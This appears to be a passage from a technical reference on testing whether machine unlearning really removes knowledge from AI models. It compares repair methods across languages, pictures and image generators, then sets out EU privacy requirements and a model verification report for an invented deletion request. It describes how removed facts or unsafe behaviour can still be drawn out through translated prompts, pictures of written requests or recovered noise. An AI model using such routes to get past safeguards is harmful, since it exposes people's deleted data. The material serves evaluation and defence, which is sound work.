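On new forget sets, COVER reduced residual access in the languages left out by 7.8% to 27.3%, compared with the average over all 20 sets. Residual access was still 0.27 to 0.45, so COVER makes better use of a limited budget but does not close the other routes. For two of the three model families, the full version chose the same languages as the simple average. On one Llama forget set, reusing the languages that had worked best on an earlier set cut residual access about three times as much as COVER did.

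The three languages that work best individually do not always work best together. For Llama, these were English, Spanish and Chinese, and using them left full leaks in 32.4% of replies, compared with 25.7% for COVER's choice of English, Arabic and Japanese.

The gains were smaller on real news documents with human translations. When prompts started at the beginning of a document, residual access fell by 6.1% for Tiny Aya and 2.6% for Qwen. Text generated from retained documents also matched the originals less closely than with an average set of languages, scoring 5.6 points lower on text similarity for Tiny Aya and 1.8 points lower for Qwen.

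Unlearning on more routes changes the weights, so it could help against people who download the model as well as people who only send queries. But the evidence comes from replies and answer probabilities, so a developer who releases the weights would still need a relearning test.

### Changing which parts of the model the unlearning edits

Unlearning can fail on other input routes because it changes the wrong layers of the network. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) compared edits to different layers. Editing early layers removed the knowledge but severely damaged the model's ability in languages left out of the training. Editing late layers preserved that ability but failed to remove the knowledge, even in the languages used for training. Their method, MUTE, edits only the middle layers, where the model's activity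 is most similar across languages.

CrossInf, the repair that Balaji and colleagues propose for vision-language models, makes a finer selection. It treats each part of a layer as a separate block, such as the query projection in layer 15. Suppose a developer has only pictures to unlearn from but wants typed requests to fail too:

1. Take about 100 examples from the picture forget set and 50 typed requests as probes.
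2. For each block, calculate how strongly each example would pull on the block's weights if the model trained on it.
3. Combine the pulls from the two sets into one score, which is high when both sets pull strongly on the same block.
4. Run ordinary unlearning on the pictures, but train only the highest-scoring 30% or 50% of blocks and freeze the rest.

Scoring the blocks added 4% to 9% to the training time. The score uses the size of each pull and ignores its direction. A high score therefore shows that both kinds of input depend on the block, but does not by itself show that forgetting would carry over between them.

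Balaji and colleagues had found that forgetting often carried over only partly from pictures to text. With CrossInf, the share of typed requests that drew a reply the classifier LlamaGuard rated unsafe fell from 13.9% to 1.4% for LLaVA, from 9.7% to zero for IDEFICS and from 2.8% to zero for InstructBLIP. With only 72 requests, LLaVA's improvement was from ten unsafe replies to one. The share of requests that LLaVA did not refuse rose from 40.3% to 43.1%, though this includes replies that disclose nothing.

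The repair did little measured harm to accuracy on ordinary picture questions. LLaVA scored 74.4%, compared with 75.3% after normal unlearning, and InstructBLIP's score hardly changed. IDEFICS's score rose from 11.5% to 31.7%, above the original model's 23.7%, perhaps because the training included questions of the same kind. CrossInf's evidence concerns harmful requests from people who can only send queries, and it may not apply to facts about individuals.

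### Changing the training objective with LingTea

LingTea, an earlier method for multilingual models, changes the part of the training objective that protects retained knowledge. *μ²-Bench* compares it with gradient ascent, GradDiff and negative preference optimisation. The benchmark has 250 invented people with 20 facts each, in 12 languages. A model learns facts about 200 of these people in four languages, then unlearns some of the people in the same four. The test also covers four languages not used for learning or unlearning.

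LingTea ranked first in 58 of 84 comparisons on the taught languages and in 72 of 84 on the held-out ones. Rankings do not show how much knowledge remains, so the table gives some of LingTea's results in the held-out languages. The privacy score compares the model's familiarity with the removed facts to its familiarity with facts about the other 50 people, whom it never learned about. A score of zero matches the reference model, a negative score means the removed facts are still too familiar, and a positive score means they are too unfamiliar.

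| Model and taught languages | Forget set | Correct answers (%) | Privacy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, Latin script | 1% | 76.9 → 73.1 | −87 → +9 |
| Gemma 3, Latin script | 3% | 80.0 → 71.0 | −82 → −9 |
| Gemma 3, other scripts | 3% | 80.0 → 75.0 | −85 → −60 |
| Qwen2.5, Latin script | 3% | 41.0 → 15.8 | −60 → +75 |

In the first row, the privacy score is close to the reference, yet the model still gave nearly as many correct answers as before unlearning. A developer who checked only the privacy score would have missed this. Unlearning had cut the average probability of the correct answers from 56% to 26%, but they mostly remained the model's most likely output.

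For every method, the researchers chose settings that kept the average probability of correct answers on retained facts at about 90% or more of its original level. That limit covered only the taught languages, so it could not prevent damage in the others. Scores on a separate test of general knowledge stayed close to the original model's. LingTea changes the weights, so a model treated with it also needs a relearning test before release.

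### Editing internal states with CAUSE

CAUSE, from Li and colleagues, freezes the original weights and adds small trainable modules to some layers. These modules adjust the model's internal activity at the end of the question and while the model writes the answer. The same modules handle both picture and typed questions, and training gives more weight to whichever route is further from its target.

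CAUSE sets that target separately for each fact and route. It compares the probability the model assigns to the fact when the name or face is shown with the probability when it is obscured. Suppose the model gives the right town a probability of 82% with the name and 10% without it. The target is then about 10%, and training penalises the model for staying above that or falling far below it.

On UMU-Bench, the fill-in-the-blank results for LLaVA-1.5 were much better than those from GradDiff on both routes:

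| Method | Target facts, picture / text | Retained facts, picture / text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88% / 74% | 90% / 71% |
| GradDiff on both routes | 32% / 28% | 40% / 33% |
| CAUSE | 14% / 20% | 82% / 63% |

Performance on retained facts fell more when the model had to write a full answer. Word overlap with the correct answer dropped from 0.77 to 0.59 with pictures and from 0.72 to 0.56 with text.

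CAUSE can help only while the developer controls how the model runs. The frozen weights still contain all of the original model's knowledge, so anyone with the files can switch off the added modules and get the original model back.

### Intervening while an image generator draws

IRECE, which Weng and colleagues propose alongside M-ErasureBench, repairs image generators without any training. It acts once, roughly a fifth of the way through drawing a picture:

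1. Read the cross-attention maps, which show where in the unfinished picture the network would place the erased concept.
2. Add the maps from all layers together and mark the areas above a threshold.
3. Replace those areas of the latent with fresh random noise, then let the model finish the picture.

The hardest test used starting noise recovered from a picture of the concept, with no prompt. IRECE reduced the share of generated pictures that contained the concept from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE, so the route remained only partly closed.

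These results don't show whether the concept has gone from the weights, because IRECE does not change them. IRECE also overwrites any outline of the concept in the recovered noise, which would reduce the rate whether or not the weights still held the concept. The method needs a network that can still locate the concept. In Weng and colleagues' main description, this is the original model, but in their detailed algorithm it is the erased model when the attacker has its weights.

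IRECE can't damage knowledge in the weights, but it can spoil images. In the examples, airplanes and ships mostly disappear, cats and dogs turn into something else, and the surroundings look largely intact. A developer should also measure how much IRECE spoils images for ordinary prompts that don't involve the concept, by comparing images generated with it on and off from the same random seeds.

The protection applies when pictures come from a service the developer runs. In the hardest test, the attacker used the erased model's weights to find the noise, but the final picture still went through IRECE. Someone running the model on their own computer could skip that step. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* makes the same point about guardrails on language models.

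### Why scoring below the reference is a fault

If the claim is that the repaired model behaves as if it had never learned the material, a score well below the reference model's contradicts it just as a score well above would. A developer who has just repaired a leak may nevertheless welcome the low score.

It can also create a new privacy problem. In the Qwen2.5 example, LingTea moved the privacy score from −60 to +75, leaving the unlearned model further from the reference than the original was, but in the opposite direction. Someone who can read token probabilities could look for people whose details the model assigns unusually low probabilities, and infer that they had asked for deletion.

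Excessive suppression often damages related knowledge. When Li and colleagues removed the part of CAUSE that limits suppression, the share of target facts recoverable by picture or text fell from 20.1% to 17.4%, but average recovery of retained facts also fell, from 66.7% to 62.5%. The test included only 48 retained facts, so the second drop is equivalent to about two facts.

The pass rule therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one, set far enough apart to allow for normal variation between reference models. The tester should apply it to each route separately, so that too much suppression in one language cannot offset too little in another. If the developer claims only that users cannot get the facts, a score below the reference does not contradict the claim, but it is still a reason to check for damage.

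### Retesting on fresh routes

Once a developer uses a route for repair, it becomes a source route. If a model fails the test in German and the developer adds German to the unlearning, a later pass in German shows that the training worked on German but gives little information about Dutch or Russian, which may have the same fault.

A route can also lose its value as a test even if the model never trains on it. CrossInf doesn't train on its typed probes, but it uses them to choose which blocks to change, so typed requests are no longer a fully held-out route. Choosing settings by their test results causes a similar problem. Balaji and colleagues tried changing different shares of the blocks and tested each share on the same 90 pictures of written requests. The table gives the percentage of requests the models did not refuse.

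| Blocks trained | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary unlearning) | 69.2 | 57.7 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 76.0 | 13.5 | 98.1 |
| 30% | 47.1 | 63.5 | 22.1 |
| 50% | 62.5 | 42.9 | 3.8 |

They report the best result for each model (47.1%, 13.5% and 3.8%), but their main experiments used 50% of blocks for LLaVA and 30% for the other two, which gave 62.5%, 63.5% and 22.1%. At that setting, InstructBLIP does worse than with no repair. LlamaGuard flagged no replies as unsafe at either 30% or 50%, so that result depends less on the percentage chosen, but it had missed most unsafe replies from unlearned models. Testing on a new set of pictures would have shown how much of the improvement was real.

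One of the COVER experiments avoided this problem. The researchers chose the languages before training, then used new documents as the material to forget. COVER's set of languages had the lowest residual access of all 20 sets in both training runs.

A developer can prepare for repairs before the first test by dividing the routes into three groups:

- **Source routes**, for the unlearning itself.
- **Repair routes**, for finding leaks, choosing settings and further training.
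- **Sealed routes**, for one final test.

The repair and sealed groups should be similarly difficult. If the repair group has German, Russian and photographs, the sealed group might have Dutch, Chinese and pictures of written questions. The sealed test also needs wordings, photographs and some facts that no repair used. If the developer repairs a sealed route that failed, that route moves to the repair group and the next final test needs a new sealed route.

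Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely, so the tester should keep count of them.

The retest should also include the old routes, with both target and retained facts, because a repair can change how a leak appears. *μ²-Bench* describes a model that answered an English question with "wolves" before unlearning and with "lobos", the Spanish word for wolves, afterwards. A scorer that looked only for the English word would have recorded a successful removal.

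## What a verification report should state

A verification report records how a developer tested a removal and what claim the results support. EU data protection rules already call for such records, but the main texts largely let developers choose the tests.

### What EU law and guidance ask for

Article 17 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679) gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay". The right applies on six grounds, including withdrawn consent and unlawful use, with exceptions such as free expression and legal claims. The article does not mention AI models or specify how to check that the data have been erased. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that how the right applies to a trained model is still under debate.

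The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's national privacy regulators, comes closer to a standard for testing in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion concerns whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. That question is broader than whether a developer has honoured one deletion request, but both depend on whether someone can get the data out. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it directly, and of obtaining them through queries, is "insignificant" for every person in the training data. Regulators should consider all the means people are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology.

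The EDPB allows regulators to expect different levels of testing for a public model and for one that only employees can use. It also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Its examples include membership inference (working out whether someone's data were in the training set) and regurgitation of training data, but not paraphrases, translations or pictures. Translating a question takes a user almost no effort, though, so it seems to be an obvious example of a means reasonably likely to be used.

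According to the opinion, the developer's records should ideally include the test results and details of who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. If a regulator cannot confirm from the records that the measures worked, it may conclude that the developer has failed to meet its duty to demonstrate compliance.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, lists unlearning as a possible response to erasure requests and suggests output filtering where unlearning is not viable. It notes that approximate unlearning may leave some of the data's influence in the model, but it sets no test for either measure. It also advises institutions that buy a model to ask how the provider tested it "across various scenarios". A good verification report would include this information.

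Article 17, the EDPB's opinion and the EDPS guidance do not require testing on more than one input route. National regulators and standards bodies such as NIST and ISO issue their own guidance on AI, so a developer should check whether stricter requirements apply.

*AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision* (Shrishak, 2025), an expert report commissioned by the EDPB, describes a common check in which researchers run a membership inference attack on the unlearned model and count a success rate of around 50%, or chance, as successful deletion. Shrishak considers this check unreliable because a well-developed model resists the attack even when nothing has been deleted. This is the same problem as a closed route, and running the attack on the original model would reveal it.

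Regulators have also begun to check how organisations handle erasure in general. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that 32 authorities gathered answers from 764 organisations and found that some used weak anonymisation instead of deleting data. *Delete and Disclose*, a summary of the findings by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, advises organisations destroying data to verify that erasure has occurred and be able to demonstrate it.

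### How much evidence is enough

The arguments for relying on a fixed benchmark are mainly practical. Privacy laws often set deadlines for deletion requests, and a developer with thousands of requests cannot commission translations and photographs for each one. A shared benchmark also gives every developer the same questions, so nobody can pick easy ones, and regulators can compare the results. Any requirement for wider testing also needs a limit, because no list of input routes is ever complete.

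Lizzo and Heck reply that a single leaking route shows that a benchmark score does not guarantee privacy. They recommend choosing the routes to test based on the privacy claim and reporting which routes a benchmark covers.

Any fixed set of questions gives comparable results at low cost, including one that covers ten routes, so the two sides disagree mainly about what the benchmark should contain. The EDPB considers the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, which offers a principled limit on the routes to test. For a public chat service, these would include rewordings, widely spoken languages and any kind of file that the service accepts. For a model that anyone can download, they would also include retraining.

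Bogen and colleagues question whether the information has to be removed from the model at all. They argue that even retraining without the data does not guarantee anything about outputs. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because some of those pictures were personal photographs that showed the character. Similarly, a model could infer someone's health from other people's records and a few details in the prompt. If the harm comes from what users see, controlling the output addresses it more directly than retraining does.

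A 2019 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union offers some legal precedent for this view. The court ruled that Google should keep certain information out of its search results in the relevant countries, without necessarily requiring its deletion from the underlying storage. Bogen and colleagues expect that regulators would judge suppression in AI models by whether the developer made a reasonable effort and by how hard the information is to extract. Testing several routes directly measures that difficulty. Extraction is easy if, for example, a Hindi translation is enough to get the information.

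Suppression is not enough for every request. Bogen and colleagues note that it would probably fall short if a law explicitly required removal from the training data. If someone objects that a company used their data without consent, even a perfect output test cannot show whether it did, so the company needs records of what it trained on.

Suppression seems acceptable in principle for a request about what users can see, provided the developer tests it on the input routes those users have. A benchmark that tests only one route is too weak for that purpose, whether the developer used suppression or unlearning.

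### A proposed minimum report

The list below is this reference's own proposal and has no official status. A report should state:

1. The claim, the access level it assumes, and whether the request concerns what users can see or how the developer used the data.
2. The exact model version, any filters and the sampling settings, with who ran the test and when.
3. The routes tested, marked as source, repair or sealed, and the routes left out, with reasons.
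4. The original model's score on each route.
5. The comparison models, and what any substitute for a reference model fails to show.
6. The number of facts, people and answers per question, the definition of a leak, and how a person checked the scoring.
7. The leak rate on each route, the worst route and the any-route leak rate, all with intervals.
8. The effort spent searching for other prompts, and the result of the same search on a control.
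9. The damage to retained knowledge on each route.
10. The verdict, and the changes that would require a new test.

For item 9, an overall average can hide harm to particular groups. Shrishak notes that some groups are more likely to request deletion and recommends checking accuracy for sub-categories after unlearning.

The report can create a privacy risk. Someone who can query the model before and after unlearning may be able to work out what the developer deleted, and a published list of names and leaking routes would make this much easier. The public version should therefore give only counts.

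The answer key is harder to handle because it consists of the personal data that people asked the developer to delete, yet nobody can score a retest without it. The developer should state what it keeps, for how long, and who can see it, and should get legal advice on whether it may keep the key. Recording the original model's answers during the first test removes one reason to keep that model.

### The report filled in for an invented request

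Suppose a company runs a chat assistant that accepts text and pictures and helps people find plumbers and electricians in a directory. 2,000 tradespeople who have left the directory jointly ask the company to delete their mobile numbers from the model. The company applies unlearning with English questions, finds that the model still reveals some numbers when asked in German, adds German questions to the unlearning, and runs a final test.

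| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | On each of four routes, users who can only send queries get fewer than 1% of the 2,000 numbers |
| Routes in the claim | Typed English and German (source); typed Hindi and pictures of the written English question (sealed) |
| System and tester | Assistant version 3.2, no output filter, normal sampling settings; company's own team, November 2026 |
| Routes left out | Speech, which the assistant does not accept; all other languages, except for a trial in Swahili |
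| Comparison | Original model; no reference model, because retraining would take months; 400 made-up tradespeople with random numbers, none of which the unlearned model gave |
| Questions | Random sample of 400 of the 2,000 people, one number each, in new wordings; 20 answers per question |
| Definition of a leak | The full number in at least one answer; a person read every apparent leak and 200 other answers per route |
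| Prompt search | 1,000 English prompts for each of 50 people; no leaks, and none for 50 made-up people |
| Relearning test | Not run, because users cannot train the model |

Each end of a range in the results is a one-sided 95% confidence limit. The retained numbers belong to 400 tradespeople who stayed in the directory.

| Route | Numbers the original gave | Leaked after unlearning | Plausible leak rate | Retained numbers given | Verdict |
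|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed English | 392 | 0 | up to 0.8% | 97% → 95% | Pass |
| Typed German | 371 | 0 | up to 0.8% | 92% → 89% | Pass |
| Typed Hindi | 318 | 14 (4.4%) | 2.7–6.8% | 79% → 62% | Fail |
| Picture of the question | 350 | 4 (1.1%) | 0.4–2.6% | 87% → 84% | Uninformative |
| Typed Swahili | 9 | 0 | up to 28% | 3% → 2% | Uninformative |
| Any route | 396 | 16 (4.0%) | 2.6–6.1% | – | – |

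The company could word its verdict like this:

> The removal does not hold, because users can still get some of the numbers by asking in Hindi or uploading a picture of the question. We found no leaks in typed English or German, and for each language taken separately, a leak rate above 0.8% is unlikely. We make no claim about other languages, deliberate attacks or people who have the model's weights.

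The words "taken separately" matter because correcting for all four routes in the claim raises the upper limits to 1.1% for English and 1.2% for German, both above the company's own limit of 1%.

The any-route leak rate is 4.0%, or about 80 of the 2,000 people, with a plausible range of roughly 50 to 120. The average over the four routes in the claim is only 1.4%, which makes the result look closer to a pass than it is. The true leak rate for Hindi could be higher than the measured one, because the model also lost many of the retained numbers in Hindi, and this general damage may be hiding some of the numbers it was supposed to forget.

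The four leaks through pictures are too few to show whether that route's leak rate is above or below the 1% limit. But they are confirmed disclosures of real people's numbers, two of which did not leak in Hindi, and the company has to deal with them whatever the report concludes about the route.

The verdict makes no claim about deliberate attacks because the prompt search provides very little evidence about them. The search found no leaks for any of the 50 people, but a success rate of up to 5.8% remains plausible, and the search covered only English.

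Passing on every route would not be enough to meet the EDPB's standard for an anonymous model. The standard requires the likelihood of exposure to be insignificant for each person, and a leak rate of 0.8% would still expose 16 of the 2,000 people. The test also does not establish whether the company has complied with Article 17.

In this case an output filter might be a better repair than more unlearning. Mobile numbers have a fixed form, so a filter could block all 2,000 in any language without further damage to the model's Hindi. The company would have to test the assistant and filter together, including on answers that spell a number out in words or write it in Devanagari digits. It would also have to keep the numbers in some form so that the filter could recognise them, a conflict that Bogen and colleagues point out for suppression in general.

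### When to test again

A verdict applies to one version of a system at one time. The EDPB asks regulators to consider technological developments and a developer's regular risk assessments, but it leaves the timing open. As part of the proposal, the developer should test again after any of these changes:

- **Further training**, even on unrelated material.
- **Another round of unlearning**, since a later deletion request changes the same weights.
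- **Compression of the weights**, or a switch to a smaller copy of the model.
- **A new kind of input or access**, such as speech, visible token probabilities, a service for further training or a public release of the weights.
- **A change to the filter, the built-in instructions or the sampling settings.**
- **A connection to web search or company files**, which could supply the deleted facts even if the model no longer contains them.
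- **A newly published attack** that the assumed users could carry out.
- **A credible complaint.** The EDPB suggests letting people report that a model has reproduced their data and explain how to make it happen again. Each such report gives the tester a new question, and possibly a new route.

A full retest is not always necessary. After a small update, the company in the example could first rerun the English and German questions and compare the results with those in the report. A new leak in either language would be enough reason to withdraw the claim for that language. If the company found no new leak, it would still need to test every route in the claim before renewing it, because an update can reopen one route and leave the others closed.
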